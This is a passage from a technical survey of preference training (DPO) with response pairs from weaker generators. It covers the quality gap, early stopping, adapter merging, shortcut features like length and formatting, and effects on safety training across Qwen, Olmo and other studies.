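Geng and colleagues show that for teachers with these accuracies, at least 90% of random pairs will improve the student if d is above 2,000. This bound is conservative, since a direct calculation with the same numbers gives about 95% at d = 100. Modern language models have billions of weights, well above both values of d. Real training also uses a limited number of questions per update, which adds noise, so the theorem requires the batch size to grow in proportion to d.

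### When to stop

Even if κ is positive, the student should not follow v indefinitely. Each step adds some useful signal and some error. The error has little effect at first because it is perpendicular to the student's own error, but it builds up and eventually dominates.

The next table shows the 80% student as it moves along v, with distance measured in multiples of its arrow's starting length. The teachers' errors are unrelated to each other in the middle column and mostly coincide in the last, with a cosine of 0.9. In both columns, neither teacher's error overlaps with the student's.

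| Distance moved | Accuracy, unrelated errors | Accuracy, mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.08 | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| 0.16 | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| No limit | 57.0% | 68.8% |

With unrelated errors, the best possible gain is only 0.2 percentage points, and training for twice as long as the best stopping time eliminates it. A student that trains indefinitely ends up less accurate than either teacher. The theorem is meant only to guarantee some improvement, so its stopping point is much earlier than the best one, at a distance of κ / (4|v|²), or about 0.015, where the gain is less than 0.1 points.

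The last column suggests a reason to take both generators from the same model family. Subtracting one arrow from the other cancels the errors that the two teachers share, so v points more directly toward the truth. The best gain rises to about 1.6 points, and the student can train for longer before its performance declines. The theorem's result for random teachers doesn't include this advantage, because it assumes their errors are independent.

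### What does not carry over to language models

The theorem shows that two teachers can improve a student that is better than both of them, but several of its assumptions fail for language models.

The most important assumption is that errors are random. Language models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes, so a small generator's errors may well overlap with the student's. As the three cases above show, whether this overlap helps or hurts depends on which generator shares the student's errors. High dimension does not protect against errors with a common cause. Curci and colleagues add that the noise can be a systematic difference in style between two generators, which more data would not average out.

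In the theorem, the average update always points in the same direction, whatever the student has learned, but in DPO the gradient depends on the student's current state, and the weight on each pair falls as its margin grows. A language model can also improve at one task while getting worse at another, which a single angle cannot represent. The numbers in the tables therefore can't be used to estimate the size of gains in practice.

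### Early stopping in Olmo 3

Language models show the rise and fall that the theorem predicts. *Olmo 3* trained models on increasing numbers of response pairs from a large and a small Qwen3 model. Performance on each kind of task rose and then fell, and the number of pairs at which it peaked varied by task. *Olmo 3* cites Geng and colleagues' theorem as one explanation.

In response, the team tuned the size of the dataset along with the learning rate, and picked the combination that did best on its development benchmarks. Geng and colleagues had similarly found that training on a subset of their about 265,000 pairs was usually slightly better than using all of them.

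The match with the theorem is only qualitative. A student's performance could also decline because it learns shortcut features, or because both responses in its pairs lose too much probability. The theorem also has a single best stopping time, while the stopping time for a model with many uses has to be a compromise between tasks where performance peaks early and tasks where it peaks late.

Training on more prompts of one type does not necessarily improve performance on that type of task. When the Olmo 3 team gave programming prompts a larger share of the data, programming scores went down. The topic of the prompts evidently matters less than how the two responses differ.

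Early stopping also makes the method depend partly on outside supervision. No judge is needed to label the preference pairs, because the way each pair is constructed determines its label, but a developer still needs reliable tests to find out when the student has stopped improving.

### Merging several weak signals

If one pair of weak generators gives a direction that is partly right, several pairs might give a better one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with a method called Preference Delta Aggregation. It has two stages:

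1. Train a separate copy of the student on the pairs from each model family. Each copy keeps the original weights frozen and learns only a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights.
2. Merge the adapters into one and add it to the student.

The simplest way to merge adapters is to average the changes they make to the student's weights. The researchers developed an alternative, Geometric Alignment Merging, which splits each change into a set of input directions, a set of output directions and a matrix that connects them. Two adapters can describe similar changes with differently oriented sets of directions, which would partly cancel if averaged directly. The method therefore rotates each set to match that of a reference adapter as closely as possible, adjusts the connecting matrix to preserve the adapter's effect, and then averages the three parts separately.

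The main student was Qwen3-8B, and every generator was weaker than it. Three model families supplied pairs for reasoning, and four supplied pairs for multi-round search. The table gives the student's average on four reasoning benchmarks and seven search benchmarks.

| Training | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single family | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| Two families, one after the other | 71.0 | 47.9 |
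| All families mixed together | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Separate adapters, simple average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Separate adapters, aligned average | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Training on one family after another made the student worse, and training on all the pairs mixed together did worse than training on the best family alone. Merging separate adapters with the aligned average did best on both tasks. On search, the mixed run used the same pairs as the merged adapters and almost the same number of training steps, so merging's advantage did not come from more data or longer training. Extending training on the best single family to a similar number of steps raised its search average only to 54.1.

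The theorem explains part of this result. Averaging the directions from four independent pairs of teachers keeps the useful signal and halves the length of the error. In the 80% example, the best gain would rise from 0.2 to about 0.8 points. But the theorem also predicts that mixing the data or training on each family in turn would work just as well, because each pair adds a fixed direction regardless of order. The large gaps in the table must therefore come from something outside the linear model. Sun and colleagues suggest conflicting gradients and forgetting of earlier training as causes.

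Some of the gain may also come from merging itself, since averaging separately trained weights often helps even when the models were trained on the same data. The search runs used ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT on the chosen responses, because DPO had lowered the share of correctly formatted responses from 97% to 83%. SFT alone on the chosen responses from one family made the student worse, so imitation is unlikely to explain the improvement.

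The researchers also examined how the students searched. The student trained on pairs from Search-R1, a family of models trained to use a search engine, adapted its search to earlier results in 89% of cases but verified information in only 5%. The student trained on pairs from Qwen3 adapted its search in 15% of cases and verified information in 76%. The student with both adapters merged adapted its search in 57% of cases and verified information in 61%. It did each less often than the better specialist, but it verified information far more often than the Search-R1 student.

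## The size of the quality gap and how far it can be controlled

According to the delta learning hypothesis, a student model improves because of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. If this is right, developers need to know how wide the gap should be and how to set it. They also need to know whether the gap itself causes the improvement, because developers usually widen it by using a better model for the chosen responses, and better chosen responses might help on their own.

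### Two kinds of gap

*Decomposing the Delta* distinguishes two meanings of "gap". The generator-level gap is the difference in ability between the two generators, which a developer sets by choosing the generators. The sample-level gap is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, which varies from pair to pair.

This variation can be larger than the gap between the generators. By the earlier estimate, the average responses of Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B differ in quality by about 1.2 standard deviations. The gap within a single pair has the same average but a standard deviation of 1.4, so 95% of pairs have a gap between −1.6 and 4.0. A negative gap means the smaller model wrote the better response.

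### What each control fixes

Developers have several ways to control the gap, and each one leaves something to chance.

| Control | What it sets | What it leaves to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of models | The average gap | The gap in each pair, and all other differences between the models |
| Wording of the negative prompt | The type of fault requested | How far the model complies |
| Changing the requirements in the prompt | How many requirements only the chosen response meets | How much each requirement matters |
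| Filtering by a judge | The judge's estimate of the gap in each pair | The judge's errors |

Researchers have measured the effects of model choice most thoroughly. The main limitation of this method is that the available models determine which sizes of quality gap are possible.

Prompts should allow finer control of the gap, because a developer can ask the same model for a slightly careless answer or a dangerous one. But neither RLCD nor DLMA compared mild descriptions with strong ones. The same wording can also produce different gaps in different models. RLCD's harmlessness prompts produced a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations with LLaMA-7B and 0.36 with LLaMA-30B, as estimated from label accuracy.

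*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) controls the gap by editing the prompt after the model has responded. Suppose a prompt asks for fewer than 100 words, a friendly tone and no bullet points. Response A is short and friendly but uses bullet points. Response B is friendly and has no bullet points but is too long. Each meets two of the three requirements, so a total score would rate them equal. The method reverses the requirement that A fails, so the prompt now asks for bullet points. A then meets all three requirements and B meets only one, which makes the gap two requirements and leaves A at least as good as B on each.

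Selecting pairs by a judge's scores gives direct control over the gap in each pair, but when the scores are noisy, the measured gap overstates the true one. If both responses come from the same generator and the judge's random error is as large as the real variation in quality, the true gap is on average half the measured gap.

### Twenty-one pairs of Qwen models

Geng and colleagues tested the effect of gap size with the seven Qwen 2.5 instruct models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and form 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap for each pair was the difference between the two models' average scores. The researchers then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT separately on each pair's dataset and compared the resulting models' average scores on 11 benchmarks.

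The student's scores rose as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, although its developers had built it very differently. Both this dataset and the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B had gaps above 0.55. Geng and colleagues use this to explain why the two datasets worked about equally well, even though GPT-4o rated the chosen responses 4.44 on average in the Tülu 3 data and only 3.98 in the Qwen data.

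Three pairs did worse than the size of their gaps would predict. The 1.5B over 0.5B pair still improved the student, but may have fallen short because 1.5B was the only chosen model much weaker than the student. The other two, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than before training.

During training on these two datasets, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues conjecture that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student learns to avoid good behavior. They did not test this, and it does not explain why 32B over 14B, which also pairs two much stronger models, did not push the student below its starting score. Another possible explanation is that the large models' responses were too similar, since Razin and colleagues found that pairs of similar responses cause the most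 damaging displacement.

To study the quality of the chosen responses, Geng and colleagues grouped the 21 datasets by the model that wrote those responses and took the best result from each group. Results improved as that model approached the student's level and changed little beyond it. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model also helped more than SFT on responses from the 72B model. The larger models had an advantage because the 72B group had six datasets to pick from and the 1.5B group had only one. The leveling-off is more convincing because it appeared despite this advantage, but the weak result for 1.5B is less convincing because the advantage may partly explain it.

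### Stronger chosen models for reasoning

*Decomposing the Delta* tested the effect of gap size in reasoning models. It trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, on 16,500 mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter model, s1-3B, wrote all the rejected responses, while the chosen responses came from one of six stronger models.

GPT-OSS-120b rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before) and signal-to-noise (how much of the text is relevant). The table shows the average gaps on these two qualities, along with each chosen model's scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics benchmark, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. For comparison, s1-3B scored 4.8 on AIME 2024 and 3.6 on LiveCodeBench.

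| Chosen model | Step coherence gap | Signal-to-noise gap | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 0.53 | 18.5 | 4.8 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 0.94 | 34.8 | 7.9 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 0.74 | 56.5 | 11.2 |
| Nemotron-8B (the student) | 2.01 | 1.18 | 61.0 | 12.1 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.21 | 55.0 | not reported |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.34 | 60.4 | 27.7 |

As the chosen model got stronger, the student's gains grew steadily in science and programming but only slightly in mathematics. The paper suggests the student had little left to gain in mathematics, where it already scored 91.2 on MATH.

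The paper attributes the gains in other subjects to the widening gap. But because the rejected model never changed, the gap could widen only if the chosen responses improved, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a wider gap from the effect of better chosen responses. The ratings also barely distinguish the strongest models. From Nemotron-8B to Nemotron-49B, the step coherence gap grew by only 0.07, while the chosen model's programming score more than doubled. Any extra benefit from the 49B model's responses may therefore come from abilities that the judge did not measure.

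### Right and wrong answers

The most obvious sample-level gap in mathematics is between a right answer and a wrong one. To test how much this gap matters, the same researchers had Nemotron-4B write every response, so the generator-level gap was zero. They built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, covering every combination of right and wrong answers.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Science score |
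|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09 |
| Right | Right | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63 |

In mathematics, the student scored about 71.1 before training and between 71.9 and 73.0 after it. Training on pairs that preferred a right answer to a wrong one helped most, and training on pairs where both answers were wrong helped least, but even preferring wrong answers to right ones raised the score. The paper concludes that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, which can differ between two responses with the same final answer.

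That explanation works for pairs with matching answers but is harder to apply to the reversed pairs. If right answers usually come with better reasoning, preferring wrong ones should have hurt the student, as reversing the labels did in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Some of the gain may instead come from something all four runs shared. For example, the researchers kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which can produce a small apparent improvement by chance.

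### Selecting the pairs with the largest gaps

The researchers also tested whether a judge could pick out the most useful pairs. They started with 16,500 pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B, ranked them by the gap on each of the five qualities, and trained the student on the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000.

The best sets of 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points on both easy and hard mathematics problems. With 5,000 pairs, the student performed about as well as with the full dataset and sometimes better. On hard problems, the full dataset gave 60% accuracy, and every set of 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently. However, the qualities overlap, and 87.1% of the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence were also in the top 1,000 for strategy coherence, which is whether the overall plan makes sense.

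The paper reports no run on 5,000 randomly picked pairs, so its results do not show how much the selection contributed. Smaller datasets sometimes work as well as larger ones without any selection, as Geng and colleagues found with their own data. Selection also requires a judge, which labeling by construction was meant to avoid. Rating 33,000 responses five times each takes 165,000 calls to the judge.

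Other attempts at filtering have failed. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, a Llama-3-8B student had a length-corrected win rate of 11.9% on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on the full dataset. Filtering by reward lowered this to 9.0%, and R.I.P., a published method that uses reward, length and reward gap, lowered it to 8.6%.

Studies disagree on whether the widest gap is best. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues describe pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one as the conventional practice. Pan and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that moderate gaps are better, but they also cite studies that favor large ones.

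### Worse rejected responses in Olmo 3 Instruct

*Olmo 3* also covers Olmo 3 Instruct, a model that answers without a long reasoning trace. Its developers first tried to update the judged preference data from an earlier model, OLMo 2, by replacing the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the responses. The new data worked no better than the old. The developers suspected that nearly all the models writing responses had become so good that the chosen and rejected responses no longer differed much.

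They then deliberately made the rejected responses worse. They made sure the judge always saw some responses from weaker models, and they used the lowest-scoring response to each prompt as the rejected one. The table shows the effect on a 7B development model, with its average on nine benchmarks and four of the individual scores.

| Preference data | Average | MATH | BigBench Hard | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
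|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 12.7 |
| Updated judged data | 55.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 14.7 |
| With weaker models added | 56.3 | 71.6 | 50.4 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| With the worst response rejected as well | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 22.0 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 21.1 |

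The second step is more informative because it changed the rejected responses but not the chosen ones. The average rose by 1.1 points, and scores improved on all nine benchmarks. Adding weaker models raised scores on six benchmarks and lowered them on three.

Pairs labeled by model size did about as well overall as the improved judged pairs, but they were much better for mathematics and worse for following precise instructions. Combining the two gave the best average, although more than two thirds of the 2.8-point lead over size-labeled pairs came from BigBench Hard.

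In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) say the team fixed DPO with the same three changes (weaker models, worst responses and size-labeled pairs). They also describe two SFT checkpoints, where the one that scored lower before DPO scored far higher after it. The value of a preference dataset therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on the quality gap.

### The case for the chosen response

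Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They trained the same student that Geng and colleagues had used, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, a reward model sorted five responses into tiers: best, high, medium, low and worst. The researchers then varied one side of the pair at a time. These are the results for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, where the average covers five benchmarks:

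| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |

Raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while lowering the rejected one from high to worst added only 2.9. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the gains were closer, at 4.4 and 2.3 points. Pan and colleagues find no consistent trend when only the rejected response changes. That matches the results on their second, smaller set of prompts, but on UltraFeedback, scores rose steadily on three of the five benchmarks as the rejected responses got worse.

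The argument for this view uses the log-ratio formula derived earlier. If β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, the ideal student exactly matches the model that writes the chosen responses, so only better chosen responses can improve it. This limit disappears at the smaller values of β that developers normally use.

Another of their theorems states that DPO cannot raise the probability of a good response that appears in none of the pairs. The theorem treats each response separately, whereas a real model generalizes. For example, the student that learned to prefer three bold sections to two later wrote 81 bold sections.

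They also analyze an online version of DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed and the student keeps writing new rejected ones. A model's probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y | x) over its own responses is zero. When β is small, all pairs keep nearly the same weight, so the rejected term in the gradient averages out. Training is then approximately SFT on the chosen responses, with a weak pull toward the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback, this online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and plain SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. The argument does not extend to rejected responses from a weaker model, because these are not drawn from the student's own distribution, so their effect does not cancel.

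### Separating the gap from the chosen response

The gap equals the quality of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so changing one of these three quantities always changes at least one other. An experiment can still hold one constant, and the competing explanations then lead to different predictions. Pan and colleagues did this with further datasets built from UltraFeedback. The table's last column gives the gains on AlpacaEval 2 from two comparisons of each kind, except in the bottom row, where the gain comes from the tier experiment above.

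| Change to the pairs | Gap | Prediction if only the gap matters | Prediction if only the chosen response matters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses improve about equally | Same | None | Gain | 7.1 and 8.7 |
| The rejected response gets worse | Wider | Gain | None | 0.8 and 1.4 |
| The chosen response improves | Wider | Gain | Gain | 10.7 |

The top row is strong evidence against the idea that only the gap matters. The second row suggests that widening the gap helps, but not by much. In one of its two comparisons, the gap more than tripled, from 1.34 to 4.51 points on the reward model's scale, but the student gained only 0.8 points.

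*Decomposing the Delta* used the design in the bottom row when it replaced the chosen model, and that design cannot separate the explanations. Pan and colleagues report another comparison with the same problem. They describe the chosen quality as constant while the gap varies, but the average reward of the chosen responses differed by 0.6 points in one case and 1.4 in the other. The resulting gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points therefore combine the effects of chosen quality and the gap.

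The 21 Qwen datasets contain comparisons of all three kinds. For example, 7B over 1.5B and 7B over 0.5B have the same chosen responses and differ only in the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues plotted the results against the gap and against the strength of the chosen model, but did not estimate the two effects together.

Geng and colleagues' findings may still be compatible with those of Pan and colleagues. They found that the quality of the chosen response mattered only up to the student's own level, and that the gap mattered only up to about 0.55 points. UltraFeedback's original responses came from models from 2023 or earlier, so many of the lower-quality chosen responses were probably worse than the student's own, and the gaps may already have been wide enough. In that range, both studies' findings would imply a large effect of chosen quality and a small effect of the gap. Nobody has checked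 this by scoring both sets of responses on the same scale.

### The case for the rejected response

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that rejected responses dominate the DPO loss, which often prevents training from making the chosen responses more probable. Their method, Bounded-DPO, limits this influence. Their claim is compatible with that of Pan and colleagues, though the two seem opposed, because a rejected response can have a large effect on the student's probabilities even if making it slightly better or worse barely changes the final scores.

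The science results in *Decomposing the Delta* also offer some evidence that the correctness of the rejected response matters. Using wrong rather than right answers as rejected responses raised the score by about 0.5 points on average, while using right rather than wrong answers as chosen responses raised it by only 0.1. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

*Instruction Quality Matters* recommends better rejected responses, the opposite of what Olmo 3's developers recommend. Its reason is the fading weight in the DPO gradient. Its experiment began with unclear prompts, which tend to produce poor responses. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt if either of the student's two responses to it received a low reward, and the student then answered the new version. The Llama-3-8B student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.8% after DPO on the rewritten data and 11.9% after DPO on the original data.

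However, clearer prompts improved both the chosen and rejected responses, so this experiment belongs in the top row of the table, where better chosen responses alone would predict a gain. A direct test would improve only the rejected responses. The second row does the reverse, and worse rejected responses gave slightly better results. Olmo 3 reports the same effect after switching to the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Fading weights may still become a problem at wider gaps or in longer training runs.

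### A wide gap that did not help

Some pairs with a wide gap barely improve the student. Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model on its original judge-labeled preference data, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. They then kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from one larger and one smaller model, and repeated this with several pairs of models. On average, the student's score fell by 0.14 points.

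One of these pairs was Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, the same two models whose responses raised the average score of Olmo 3's 7B development model by 5.7 points. The student, prompts and benchmarks all differed, so the difference in results has several possible causes, but it shows that the gap between the two generators is not enough on its own to produce improvement.

Curci and colleagues trained six other students on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Half got worse, and the rest stayed the same or gained much less than they did from the judged data. The larger model did write better responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in other differences between the two fixed generators.

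## Differences between generators that have nothing to do with quality

A shortcut feature is a property of a response that predicts whether it is the chosen one but does not make it better. Length and formatting are common examples. Suppose a larger model often uses bullet points, a smaller one rarely does, and a developer labels every response from the larger model as chosen. The student can then widen the margin in most pairs by making bullet points more probable, whether or not their content is good.

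### Predicting the label from one feature

Curci and colleagues work out how much a single yes-or-no feature gives away. Let p_c be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have the feature, and p_r the share of the rejected generator's. Someone who can see only this feature should pick the response that has it, or toss a coin if both or neither do. The guess is right with probability

p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r)

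If the rejected generator shows the feature more often, the better guess is the response without it, and the last term becomes ½(p_r − p_c).

Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected generator in 30%. Only the chosen response has bullet points in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), and only the rejected response has them in 6% (0.2 × 0.3). Picking the response with bullet points, and guessing at random when both or neither have them, would therefore identify the chosen response in 56% of pairs plus half of the remaining 38%, or 75% in total.

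The result holds even when the two responses are not independent, although the derivation assumes they are. It depends only on how much more often the feature appears only in the chosen response than only in the rejected one, and that difference always equals p_c − p_r.

Features that each predict the label weakly can predict it more accurately in combination. If a feature appears in 60% of the chosen generator's responses and 40% of the rejected generator's, it predicts the label with 60% accuracy. Ten unrelated features of this kind together predict it with 81% accuracy.

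The log-ratio formula gives the reward that ideal training would attach to a feature. In the bullet point example, a response with bullet points gets a reward log(0.8/0.3) − log(0.2/0.7), or about 2.2, higher than one without. If the chosen generator is also right 60% of the time and the rejected one 40%, and correctness is unrelated to formatting, a right answer gets a reward only about 0.8 higher than a wrong one. Learning the formatting difference can also reduce how much the model learns about correctness, because the weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, regardless of the cause.

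### Why a larger dataset does not help

Random labeling errors partly cancel out in a large dataset, but the stylistic differences between a fixed pair of generators stay the same throughout. If bullet points predict the label 75% of the time, they will still do so in a dataset of a million pairs.

An average over the whole dataset can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the chosen generator puts its final answer in a box in 90% of math responses and 10% of programming responses, while the rejected generator does the reverse. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both, each generator uses boxes half the time, and the formula gives 50%, no better than chance. But the student's input also includes the prompt, so it can learn to favor boxes in math and avoid them in programming, which predicts the label 90% of the time.

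A varied pool of generators can weaken a shortcut if the same model sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. The formula then uses the average difference over all pairs. Suppose a judge compares the two generators from the bullet point example. If each wins half the time, the average difference is zero and bullet points don't help predict the label. If the generator that uses more bullet points wins 60% of the time, the average difference is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and bullet points predict the label correctly 55% of the time.

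Curci and colleagues note two limits to this remedy. The generators must vary within each type of prompt, because the student can learn a separate shortcut for each type. If stronger models tend to write longer responses, length will predict the label even in a large pool.

### Length and style in fixed pairs

Curci and colleagues compared fixed pairs of models with OLMo 2's judged data. Every run used 128,000 preference pairs, and the generators wrote no reasoning traces. The table shows how often the chosen response was longer, the median difference in length in characters, and the change in the student's average score. The 1B student is OLMo 2 after SFT, tested on four benchmarks. The last column averages the results for four chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, tested on seven benchmarks.

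| Preference data | Chosen longer | Median difference | 1B student | Four chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged, many models | 55% | 64 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

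Length is an obvious shortcut in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but it can't explain the poor results by itself. Two of the 1B student's three losses came with the OLMo 2 pairs, which have almost no length difference. The training objective was also length-normalized, which reduces the advantage of long responses.

Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features of each response to a set of grade-school math problems, including boxed answers, bold text, bullet points and the number of LaTeX symbols. They then trained a simple classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones using only these features, and tested it on prompts it had not seen.

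The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn chosen response scores above a randomly drawn rejected one, which is 50% for guessing. The AUROC was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias and 100% for another pair, picked to show how extreme the problem can become. The results cover only math, where answer formats vary a lot, and the paper gives no figure for the judged data, so it is unclear how much of the separation is specific to fixed pairs.

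The students' high accuracy at ordering fixed pairs may also point to shortcuts. Curci and colleagues argue that the quality difference was the same in both datasets, so the extra accuracy must come from shortcuts. But they had replaced the responses, and the difference between a 32B model's answer and a 0.6B model's may be easier to learn. The weak benchmark results are better evidence of shortcuts than the high accuracy is.

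The direct test would be to remove the shortcut features and retrain. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical because the features vary by topic and nobody can list them all in advance. They instead tested whether a more varied pool of generators would help.

### Mixing more generators

They built two mixed datasets without a judge. The first takes chosen responses from the three largest models already in use and rejected responses from four smaller ones. The second uses nine models from several families. Size is a poor guide to quality across families, so they sorted the nine into three tiers by benchmark scores and always labeled the response from the higher tier as chosen.

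The table gives the change in each student's average over seven benchmarks.

| Student | Average of single pairs | Seven models mixed | Nine models in tiers | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Each mixture beat the average single pair for three of the four students, though not the same three. The seven-model mixture is the better test of variety because it reuses models from the single pairs. The nine-model mixture also changed which models wrote the responses, so a different quality gap could explain part of its larger gains.

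Those gains came mainly from IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, where all four students did better with the nine-model dataset than with single pairs. On the other six benchmarks combined, two students did better with the nine-model dataset and two did worse.

The tiers also leave much of the shortcut in place. Top-tier models always write chosen responses and bottom-tier models always write rejected ones, so only the middle tier appears on both sides. If the three pairings of tiers are equally common, the average difference in any feature between chosen and rejected responses is two thirds of the difference between the top and bottom tiers. A judge can reverse the order in individual pairs, which may be one reason the judged data did better.

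Sun and colleagues independently tested mixing generators with two students, Qwen3-8B and Tülu-3-8B, on two kinds of task. The mixture beat the average single pair in three of four comparisons, by less than a point each time, but lost to the best single pair in all four. Mixing generators therefore protects a developer from relying on a bad pair, but a good pair can work better.

### Safety training with a stronger model's responses

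Shortcuts may be more harmful in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, changing only the source of the responses.

In three of the datasets, the student wrote every rejected response, while the chosen one came from either GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original human-labeled data. In two others, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool of 6 or 11 models. In another, it picked both from several of the student's responses. The researchers also trained on the original human-labeled pairs.

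They then gave each student 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the percentage that received a 5, so lower is better.

| Preference data | Average of six students | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over the student's | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's response over the student's | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's response over the student's | 54% | 30–66% |
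| Best over worst from 6 models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original human-labeled pairs | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best over worst from the student | 14% | 1–29% |

The student's own ranked responses gave the lowest rate for every model. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, each student's average on general benchmarks stayed within about two points across all the data sources, so a developer who checked only general ability could miss a large difference in safety.

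The training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were used as chosen, but stayed fairly high and fell slowly with the student's own ranked responses. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the student's almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the students had learned to recognize superficial differences. Across all their datasets, safety was best when chosen and rejected responses were moderately easy to separate. They suggest that pairs that are very hard to separate contain too little information about safety.

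They looked for the shortcut in the pairs with human-chosen responses, which had led to a 51% rate of harmful responses. Matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses lowered the rate only to 49%. Removing leftover formatting from the student's responses raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses raised it to 53%. If a shortcut caused the poor safety, it was not length, formatting or relevance alone.

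Another weakness of the design is that changing the source of the pairs also changed the chosen responses. A student may learn safety better from its own best responses because they are easier for it to reproduce, even if no shortcut is involved. The reward model also ranked the student's own responses by safety, but nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was safer than the student's. The two pools are a fairer comparison because their labels came from the same kind of ranking, and they still did worse than the student's own responses. An experiment would have to keep the chosen responses fixed to isolate the effect of the rejected ones.

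*More is Less* can be reconciled with the advice to use more generators because the two studies start from different baselines. Curci and colleagues compare a pool with a fixed pair. Wang and colleagues also find pools safer than fixed pairs, but their best method uses one generator for both the chosen and rejected responses. This makes p_c and p_r equal before the reward model picks responses, so the label can no longer be predicted from differences between generators. The ranking can still introduce a shortcut if the reward model favors, say, longer responses.

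### The same two models, with different results

The pair of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised the average score of Olmo 3's 7B development model by 5.7 points, but raised that of the 1B OLMo 2 student by only 0.7. The two experiments differed in several ways, and no experiment has tested these differences separately.

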